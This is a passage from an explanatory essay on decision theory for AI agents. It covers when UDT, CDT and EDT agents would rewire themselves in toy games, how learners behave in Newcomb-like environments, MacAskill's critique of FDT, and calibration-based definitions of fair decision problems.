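A is better than B by 0.1 whatever the agent does later. But if choosing A is a sure sign that the agent will later choose Y, and choosing B is a sure sign that it will choose X, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8. This is Newcomb's problem with the agent's later self as the predictor, and the independence assumption excludes it.

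Another version drops that assumption and has the agent try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent does not need to try the self-modifications, because fairness lets it learn their value from their twins. But the proof assumes that each combination always has the same average reward, which rules out traps. In a world with traps, an agent that never stops trying everything runs the risk that Cohen and colleagues described. The note therefore removes one idealisation but relies on others, and whether all of them can be removed at once is still an open question.

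### When any action may disrupt the agent

In *Communication & Trust*, the follow-up to the March 2025 theorems, Demski no longer treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions, because any action may disrupt the agent's computation. Pressing a button might jolt a loose wire, and soldering is just an action that is very likely to change what the agent does next.

In notes posted under the name abramdemski (2025), he says the paper grew out of a talk on his earlier work. Garrabrant was in the audience and thought of improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. The button game suggests why this might help. If on the first try the agent can leave itself a note recording which button it pressed, its best response to a note about green is to press green, so it can coordinate with itself without any soldering.

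Theorem 3's conclusion still holds when soldering is unreliable, as long as fairness holds for every possible result. Suppose a soldering mistake could leave the robot with any of several later actions. Under the theorem's assumptions, forcing any one of these is worth no more than the best ordinary action, so an average over them is worth no more either. The robot therefore still has no reason to rewire itself when rewiring sometimes fails.

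Ordinary actions that can go wrong are a bigger problem, as with the worn contact in the button game. With a one in ten chance of pressing red by mistake on the second try, the agent valued pressing green at $9. If the agent could only reduce that chance to one in fifty by rewiring itself, rewiring would be worth $9.80, so the agent would still strictly prefer it.

The rewiring makes this agent more likely to do what its decision procedure would have chosen anyway, much as a protective case would, so the agent is not trying to get rid of the procedure. The original conclusion, that no self-modification is strictly better than every ordinary action, is therefore too strong when every action can disrupt the agent. A theorem for this setting has to distinguish an agent that protects its procedure from one that replaces it.

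Demski could not simply reuse the original proof with a new assumption, so if the essential picture survived here, he had to find a new argument for it. He writes that he began with an informal sketch that turned out to be wrong, and that he discarded several drafts of a formal proof.

### Learners in Newcomb-like environments

The learning guarantees can be tested in a similar way. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the average reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores. Standard theorems show that, in ordinary environments with finitely many states, such a learner ends up with an optimal policy if it explores enough and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate. These theorems assume that the environment responds only to the actions the learner takes.

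In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues let rewards also depend directly on the learner's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Their motivating example is self-driving cars. Engineers might have a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But once other drivers know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the experiment suggested.

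In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box always holds 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not which action the learner will draw from it, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the learner's chance of taking only that box.

| Chance of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Overall average |
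|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But whatever its policy, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so it takes both increasingly often, and its overall average falls from 10 to 5.

This seems to conflict with Kosoy's remark that almost any reasonable learner takes one box when Newcomb's problem repeats. That remark applies when the predictor foresees each individual choice. Taking one box then always yields 10 and taking both always yields 5, and an ordinary learner discovers this. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows only the probability of each choice. They consider this more realistic for AI systems, because a program's choices can be practically random even if others can read its code and work out the probabilities.

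Their general theorem is that a learner whose estimates become accurate, and which eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if each action it may select is at least as good as every alternative, given that the agent is following that policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually notice the better action and move towards it. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on policies that aren't ratifiable. For example, it may take one box forever because it never learns accurately what taking both would pay.

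A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent with the same policy, and each receives 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. A learner that chooses *b* 99% of the time finds that *b* yields 0.99 on average and *a* only 0.02, so it never moves to the better policy of always choosing *a*. UDT 1.0 goes wrong for the same reason in the button game when it expects to press red on the other try.

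Sometimes a learner can't reach the best policy even when it is the only ratifiable one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the man will be. If Death can predict only the man's policy, the man should toss a coin. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action looks best cannot settle on even odds, so its policy never converges. A softmax learner, which gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates, can do better. In a variant where the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found in simulations that a softmax learner reliably learned this policy as long as it became more decisive slowly enough.

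Even this learner fails in what they call the Repellor Problem. The problem has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/3. Whenever the learner gets close to that policy, what it learns pushes it away again, and they prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They suspect that something similar happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, if a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth -10. They simulated this game and found that learners kept switching between the three moves in longer and longer cycles, but they have not proved that this continues forever.

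The guarantee of an optimal policy is therefore lost in general. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like, and a mixture of the two predictors shows how this could restore the guarantee. Suppose that on a fraction λ of days the predictor knows only the learner's policy, and on the rest it foresees the actual choice. Taking one box then earns 10(1 − λ) − 5 more on average than taking both, so the learner still finds the best policy if λ is below one half. Just above one half, the learner switches to taking both boxes and its average reward drops from 10 to 5. In Newton's case a small neglected force causes only a small error, whereas here the neglected influence does no lasting harm below the threshold and halves the reward just above it.

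One could also change the learner so that it assigns values to whole policies instead of single actions. It can then discover that always taking one box pays 10 and always taking both pays 5. Other researchers have shown that such learners converge to the policy, among those they consider, with the highest expected utility in EDT's sense. Bell and colleagues think that this method could avoid the failures they found, but they don't yet know how practical it would be.

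Not everyone would call the original learner's behaviour in Newcomb's problem a failure. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable, and those who think it does can reply, as defenders of CDT do, that the problem rewards irrationality.

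## What counts as success when an assumption is removed

A causal decision theorist who says that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality admits that people who follow her theory earn less there, but denies that this counts against the theory. Anyone who judges a theory when the assumptions of its theorems fail must similarly decide whether a bad result reveals a defect in the theory or only an unreasonable problem and, if the result does count, how bad it is.

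### The dispute over fair problems

For Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent in a fair problem may do worse because of its choices, but not merely because of how it reasons. They argue that an agent controls what it does, though it may not control which decision procedure it runs. Defenders of CDT could therefore object if Newcomb's predictor scanned their brains and fined everyone who reasoned causally, but not if she only predicts which boxes they will take.

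The outcome must also depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her game isn't fair by this definition, because she responds to behaviour in a different problem. Whether a game is fair therefore depends on how we divide up problems. The lizards of Lizard World reward agents according to what they would do on Earth, which is fair if Earth and Lizard World are branches of one problem but not if they are separate problems.

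MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, finds the appeal to fair problems weak, because nobody has defined them or explained why doing best in them matters. He also thinks it begs the question, because causal decision theorists calculate that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, so they will not agree that they did worse.

MacAskill's more basic objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares compare things of different kinds. Philosophers propose causal decision theory (CDT) as an account of which act is right, not of which procedure would leave an agent best off over its life. The best procedure depends on the world the agent lives in. If people burn adherents of functional decision theory (FDT) at the stake, for example, a parent should hope that her child adopts something else. In ordinary life, he thinks, the best procedure is a collection of rules of thumb,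 because no human brain could do the calculations these theories require.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call the burnings unfair. People were still arguing about such cases in 2026, when *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* used the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. One reply was that people call these problems unfair because anyone can construct one against any theory. That is a good reason to ignore the torture example, but it doesn't give MacAskill a way to decide which problems to take seriously.

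In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski agrees that the original paper should have defined fairness precisely in some simple setting. He suggests one-player games drawn as trees, where chance determines some branches and the agent chooses the others. Omega's prediction appears in the tree as another point where the agent makes the same choice. Payoffs depend only on the path through the tree, so an agent cannot lose out merely because of how it reasons, and fairness needs no separate definition. Demski calls a policy optimal if it has the highest expected utility under the probabilities that define the game.

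### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's own test case shows what one must accept along with this standard. An agent must take one of two open boxes, and can see that the left one holds a bomb and the right one is empty. Taking the left box means burning to death, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she had predicted "right".

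FDT recommends the left box. Under FDT, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's simulation. If the procedure chose the left box, there would almost certainly be no bomb. A policy of taking the left box is fatal only when the predictor errs, while taking the right box costs $100 almost every time. Given the stated probabilities, taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

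MacAskill considers this absurd. He thinks any theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcomes should choose the best one. Demski compares the objection to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls it irrational. But MacAskill's agent can still walk away for $100, whereas an ordinary gambler can't withdraw a bet after seeing the dice.

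Wei Dai pointed out that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken the left box, so an agent that does see one knows that the predictor made a mistake. In that case UDT recommends the right box, as MacAskill does. If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A person who cares only about herself, and not her copies, still has reason to take the right box, because a simulation will end no matter which box it chooses. Dai concludes that UDT cannot represent such a person's values, since it gives her no way to care about one copy more than another in the same situation.

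In his comments, Demski also proposed that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a definite way to put agents into the situation, and should judge agents by how well they do when that method is used. An agent that takes the left box will almost never see the bomb, and with a perfect predictor it never would.

### Problems that an agent cannot be in

Demski makes this rule more precise in his 2026 essay defending calibration. Philosophers usually start with what he calls a *decision-point*, an agent's beliefs at one moment and the actions open to it. This suits an adviser, because a person asking for advice already has beliefs and options. A designer, however, wants to know how a whole procedure will perform. Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a course of events, possibly with some randomness. The result can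 depend on what the procedure would do at various decision-points, including imaginary ones, but not on the procedure's source code.

This builds much of fairness into the definition. It does not exclude every awkward case, since the rule could still punish everyone who acts as Fiona would. But it lets us run a problem and check whether the agent's beliefs about its situation are true.

The Smoking Lesion problem fails this check. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer. The pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends smoking because it doesn't cause cancer. On the usual account, EDT recommends against it because smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

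Suppose that half the population has the lesion, that 95% of those who have it smoke, and that 5% of the others do. These numbers produce alarming statistics, but the statistics stop being true when every member of the population follows the same theory:

| | General population | Everyone follows CDT and smokes | Everyone refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer among smokers | 94.1% | 50% | there are no smokers |
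| Cancer among non-smokers | 5.9% | there are no non-smokers | 50% |

A CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so its smoking is no evidence of the lesion. If it knows that it follows CDT, it must reject the statistics or decide that they don't apply to agents like itself. Demski concludes that one cannot consistently put a CDT agent in Smoking Lesion. The last column suggests a similar defence of EDT. An EDT agent that refrains because of the statistics gives up $1,000 and gains nothing, but it does so because someone gave it false information.

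Demski usually counts it in a theory's favour when agents that follow it cannot get into some bad situation. He allows for exceptions, and evidential decision theory (EDT) shows that passing this test is not enough. An EDT agent that is certain it won't take some action cannot calculate what to expect from it, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Suppose we tell such an agent that it is certain to take the worse of two options. It cannot compare that option with the better one, so it takes the worse one and makes our statement true. Its beliefs are then perfectly calibrated, but its choice is still bad. Demski calls this a real defect, and one of his remedies is to give every action some small probability, as if the agent's hand might slip.

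### Two kinds of calibration

Transparent Newcomb is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. Omega predicts what the agent would do if it saw $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there only if the agent would leave the small box. Suppose the agent sees that the large box is full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, since the agent can see that the money is already there. UDT recommends leaving the small box, because only agents with that policy find the large box full.

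Demski's intuition is that this problem is well defined, though it may look as defective for CDT as Smoking Lesion because an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one. He offers two definitions of calibration that treat the problem differently.

*Observation calibration* compares the agent's beliefs with the facts only when the agent really makes the observation. If the agent never makes it, the problem passes because there is nothing to compare. We can therefore put a causal agent into Transparent Newcomb. Omega works out that the agent would take both boxes and leaves the large one empty, so the agent finds only $1,000. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) finds $1,000,000 and takes it. Both results count, so UDT earns more on this problem. More generally, no procedure earns more on average on an observation-calibrated problem than UDT with the right prior.

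*Subjective state calibration* also counts the occasions when Omega only imagines the agent. When Omega considers what a causal agent would do with a full box, the imagined agent believes the box is full although it is empty, so the problem is miscalibrated for CDT. We can repair the problem by having the agent see a box that *appears* full and requiring the agent to know how often Omega is only imagining the situation.

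CDT then gives different advice. Leaving the small box causes Omega to fill the real large one if the agent is imaginary, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. An agent that cares how much its real self receives should therefore leave the small box if its probability of being imaginary is above about one in a thousand. If its policy is to take both boxes, every full box it sees is imaginary, and if its policy is to leave the small one, half of them are, so the probability is far above the threshold either way. This resembles Neal's argument that CDT favours taking one box when the predictor has to simulate the person who chooses.

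The same repair works for counterfactual mugging. An agent told that the coin landed heads must assign a probability of one half to the possibility that the coin really landed tails and Omega is only imagining the agent. Paying is then worth $45 even to an agent that updates. Demski says this kind of calibration favours updateful theories, because it allows only problems in which an updateful agent has the information it needs to choose well.

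He leans towards observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. He can translate nearly every problem that uses subjective state calibration into one that uses observation calibration, but he does not see how to do the reverse without restricting what predictors can do. He says he could change his mind. Subjective state calibration also needs a rule for how an agent should count its imaginary copies. If Omega imagines the agent nine more times and does nothing with the result, observation calibration is unaffected, but the beliefs that subjective state calibration requires of the agent can change.

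UDT's advantage comes with a drawback, as Demski acknowledges. UDT needs a prior, which someone has to supply, and a different problem may call for a different prior. CDT and EDT need little more than the beliefs an agent should have when it chooses, which are given in the problem description, though CDT also needs to know what causes what.

So calibration alone can't settle the dispute between updateless and updateful theories. Someone who rejects UDT can agree that an agent needs true information but insist that this includes whether the agent is imaginary. MacAskill's bomb raises the same difficulty, since Dai's answer depended on whether the agent might be the predictor's simulation.

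### Advice for the partly rational

David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed causal decision theory, rejected this kind of restriction in 1981, in reply to the *tickle defence* of EDT. According to this defence, a lesion can affect an agent's decision only by affecting what it believes or wants, for example by giving it a craving for cigarettes. Once the agent has noticed the craving, its choice is no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT can recommend smoking too. Lewis granted that a Newcomb problem therefore can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought we can still ask what a partly rational agent should choose, and whether its method of deciding will guide it correctly.

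Demski attributes the disagreement to the difference between advising and designing. An adviser has to help people even if they have flaws, but a designer doesn't introduce flaws on purpose. This answers Lewis only in part, because designers build things with flaws they can't avoid. Demski accepts that agents may lack direct access to their beliefs, preferences or decision procedure.

Demski replies that such an agent should still learn about its own behaviour over time. A smoker who has never examined her motives can notice that she lights a cigarette after every meal, which gives her most of the information that the tickle defence needs. Calibration is thus the result of learning, and Demski uses it as a substitute for a theory of how the agent learns. But learning may never succeed. An agent with a dogmatic prior, for instance, never finds out that its beliefs are wrong. If everyone excused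 its losses because it was miscalibrated, nobody would look for a better way to learn.

One can accept Lewis's question without blaming a decision theory for every loss its followers suffer from ignorance. If agents following two theories have the same faulty beliefs, and one theory does much better over a range of likely errors, that is a reason to prefer it. A theory that fails badly when an agent makes a small mistake about itself puts the agent in more danger than a theory that does not, even if both give the same advice to an agent that makes no mistakes.

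### Four ways to grade a failure

If a failure counts, there are several ways to judge how serious it is. Demski's criterion is that the agent should choose a reasonable successor given its situation, where the agent's own beliefs and values determine what is reasonable.

An engineer might want *proportion*, meaning that if an assumption is nearly true, its failure should do little harm, as a slightly bent ruler gives slightly wrong measurements. A learning theorist would be more interested in an *outside measure*, such as regret, which does not depend on what the agent expected. Demski said he would prefer a more general theory that tiles under weaker assumptions. Someone who wants this looks for an *explanation*, a theory from which we could have predicted which successor the agent would choose.

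Of these, proportion is the easiest to make precise, because the proof of Theorem 3 by Demski and colleagues compares a series of expected utilities, and we can track how an error affects each one. As before, *m* is a self-modifying action, *m̂* is its harmless twin, and *f* is the later action that *m* forces. The agent does *x* now and *y* later, where *x* must be an ordinary action, and *j* is the later half of the best joint plan.

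Suppose that Fine-Grained Fairness fails by at most *d*. Then real self-modification is worth at most *d* more than pretending to modify oneself and doing *f* anyway. Suppose also that Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most *e*, so that the agent values "I will do my half of the best plan" at no more than *e* below the best plan it can name. If the other assumptions hold exactly, we get:

| Step | Reason |
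|---|---|
| *V*(*m*) ≤ *V*(*m̂*, *f*) + *d* | Fine-Grained Fairness fails by at most *d* |
| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *y*) + *d* | Doing *m̂* now and *f* later is one of the plans in the comparison |
| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *j*) + *e* + *d* | Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most *e* |
| = max *V*(*x*) + *e* + *d* | Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The agent therefore never expects to gain more than *e* + *d* by modifying itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience* proves the *e* part of this bound, and adding *d* changes only the first line of the proof. The errors add rather than multiply because each enters the proof once and no later step changes it.

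We can't improve on this bound in general. For the agent in the button game that was only 90% sure which button belonged to the best plan, *e* was $1, the difference between $9 and $10. If an inspector also pays $1 for real rewiring, *d* is $1. Rewiring is then worth $11 and the best ordinary action is worth $9, so the agent gains $2 by rewiring, which is exactly *e* + *d*.

The bound applies to the agent's own estimate of its gain. If the agent wrongly believes that two circuits are equally good, a one-cent bonus is enough to make it install the worse one, and the real loss could be any size. The bound also covers only one modification at a time, so an agent that expects to gain a cent from each of a thousand modifications may end up with a very different successor.

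### Why coordination has no such bound

Action Coordination is harder to relax because it requires *s*, the best later action taken by itself, to be the same action as *j*, rather than comparing two amounts. If they differ, doing *s* may be worth far less than doing *j* as part of the best plan, even if *s* is only slightly better when the agent considers the later moment alone.

For example, suppose that in the button game two reds pay one cent instead of $5, while two greens still pay $10. The agent is practically certain that it will press red on its other try. On each try, pressing red is worth about a cent and pressing green almost nothing, so UDT 1.0 prefers red by a cent. Pressing green while rewiring itself to press green again is worth $10. The agent therefore has a $9.99 incentive to rewire itself, even though it prefers red by only a cent, the game is fair, and it has complete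 faith in the best joint plan.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* can still limit the damage by using the probability that *s* and *j* differ instead of the size of the mistake. If this probability is at most *q* under each of the suppositions that the proof compares, the failure adds at most 2*q* times the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. In a game with prizes between zero and $10, if *q* is 1%, the failure adds at most 20 cents. But this bound is useless in the one-cent example, where the agent is certain that the two actions differ.

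### UDT 1.0 and the button game

In the original button game, UDT 1.0 gained $5.50 by rewiring itself when it expected to press red on the other try. The game had no unfairness to which this gain could be proportionate. UDT 1.0 did well by the other standards. Its successor presses green twice and earns $10, the most anyone can earn in the game. Without the soldering iron, the agent presses red twice and earns $5.

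So UDT 1.0 loses money when it *can't* modify itself, and it wants to modify itself because of how it chooses single actions. We can explain the modification because UDT 1.1, with the same prior and values, would press green twice without modifying itself. A theorist who knew only UDT 1.1 could have predicted what the modified agent would do.

### The agent that stops its later self from cooperating

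The correlation counterexample, in which an agent bound its later self not to cooperate with a distant agent, is less favourable to UDT. The choice was reasonable from the agent's point of view, since it expected 9 from binding its later self and 7 from leaving it free.

The gain also grows with the size of the violation. It shrinks as the early choice's correlation rises, and it reaches zero while Fine-Grained Fairness is still violated by 3.

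The result is less definite by an outside measure because it depends on how the distant agent really behaves. If the agent's beliefs are right, binding its later self earns it 2 more. But if its early choice has the same correlation as its later one and the agent has failed to notice, binding earns 4, while leaving the later self free would have earned 7. Even accurate beliefs can lead to a poor result when both sides reason this way, as Finnveden's Alice and Bob did. If each was right that the other's choice was independent of their own, neither could have improved the result alone.

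There is no complete explanation yet either, since Finnveden has no algorithm for such a successor and leaves out predictors.

### The causal agent's successor

Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory rewrites itself on Monday, before Newcomb's predictor examines it on Tuesday and sets out the boxes on Wednesday. This raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so rewriting itself is reasonable by its own standards.

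A causal agent is also selective about which commitments it makes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, before the prediction, it would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box because this improves its chance of $1,000,000. It would refuse a commitment not to smoke in Smoking Lesion because that does nothing for its health.

A defender of CDT can even claim proportion. Suppose she offers a theorem that CDT tiles when nobody can predict the agent, and then gradually relaxes the assumption:

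| Predictor's accuracy | What the causal agent gains by rewriting itself |
|---|---|
| 50.05% | $0 |
| 51% | $19,000 |
| 75% | $499,000 |
| 99% | $979,000 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the predictor gets worse. CDT looks better by this standard than UDT 1.0, which had a strong reason to rewire itself in the button game because of a preference worth one cent. We can also describe the causal agent's successor exactly, which is a better explanation than Finnveden can give for the successor in the correlation counterexample. When the predictor examines the agent after the rewriting, the causal agent's successor earns as much as an updateless agent.

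We cannot say from these four standards alone that UDT fails gracefully and CDT does not, so we need something else to distinguish the theories.

One candidate is the point at which each theory fails. The causal agent wants to rewrite itself even in a fair problem that it understands perfectly and where modifications always work. Measured against the assumptions of Demski and colleagues, *d* and *e* are both zero, yet the agent still gains $979,000. The table above looks proportionate only because it starts from an assumption that only CDT needs. Wanting to self-modify in a fair problem separates CDT from UDT 1.1, which never strictly prefers to do so, but not from UDT 1.0, which wants to rewire itself in an equally fair button game.

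We can learn more from whether the later self would *accept* the change. Suppose that after each modification we tell the later self what happened and offer to undo it. In the button game, an agent that learns it has rewired itself can infer that its first press was green, so it keeps the wiring and collects $10. Now suppose that on Monday the causal agent arranged for a machine to stop it from taking the small box on Wednesday, without changing how it thinks. In front of the boxes, it would be glad that the opaque one was probably full, but it would pay up to $1,000 to switch the machine off, so its earlier and later selves would work against each other even though they want the same money.

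Demski thinks good advice should not produce this kind of conflict. He compares an agent to an animal, whose heart, teeth and skin serve a common purpose, and argues that an agent's decisions should do the same. He tentatively proposes that a procedure creates conflict if some alternative would be better for at least one of the agent's decision-points and worse for none.

The conflict would not trouble MacAskill, because he favours a view he calls *global* causal decision theory. It assesses acts, characters and rules separately, each by its expected effects, so it can endorse both the disposition to take one box and the act of taking two. Demski answers that CDT fails by its own measure of success, because an agent using CDT to choose a procedure for later problems would often choose something closer to FDT. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy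 should consist of the best acts. A global causal decision theorist denies this, and can add that the conflict between Monday and Wednesday is a familiar kind, like that of a dieter who locks the pantry to avoid eating later.

The successor's dependence on the date of the examination is harder to accept. It judges every choice by the causal relations at the moment of rewriting, so it still takes both boxes if the predictor examined the agent on Sunday. If half of all examinations happen before the rewriting, the successor averages $500,500, while an agent that always takes one box averages $990,000. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent on Monday could not affect an examination held on Sunday. This is true on CDT's account of what an agent can affect, but a designer who has to choose a procedure before any examination would still be better off with UDT.

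Some forms of this criticism also apply to UDT 1.0. In the correlation counterexample, the later self would rather cooperate, so it would undo the binding if it could. Its conflict with its earlier self has the same structure as the causal agent's, and the successor Finnveden describes also depends on which correlations existed before its parent made the change.

The two theories differ in how easily the conflict arises. With the usual sums in the boxes, it arises for the causal agent whenever someone can predict its choice slightly better than chance and makes the prediction after the agent has had an opportunity to rewrite itself. For UDT 1.0, the correlation between the agent's choice and the decisions of others must be above the ratio of cost to benefit for the later choice and below it for the earlier one. How often this happens depends on how similar an agent's early and late decisions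 are to the decisions of others, which no one has measured.
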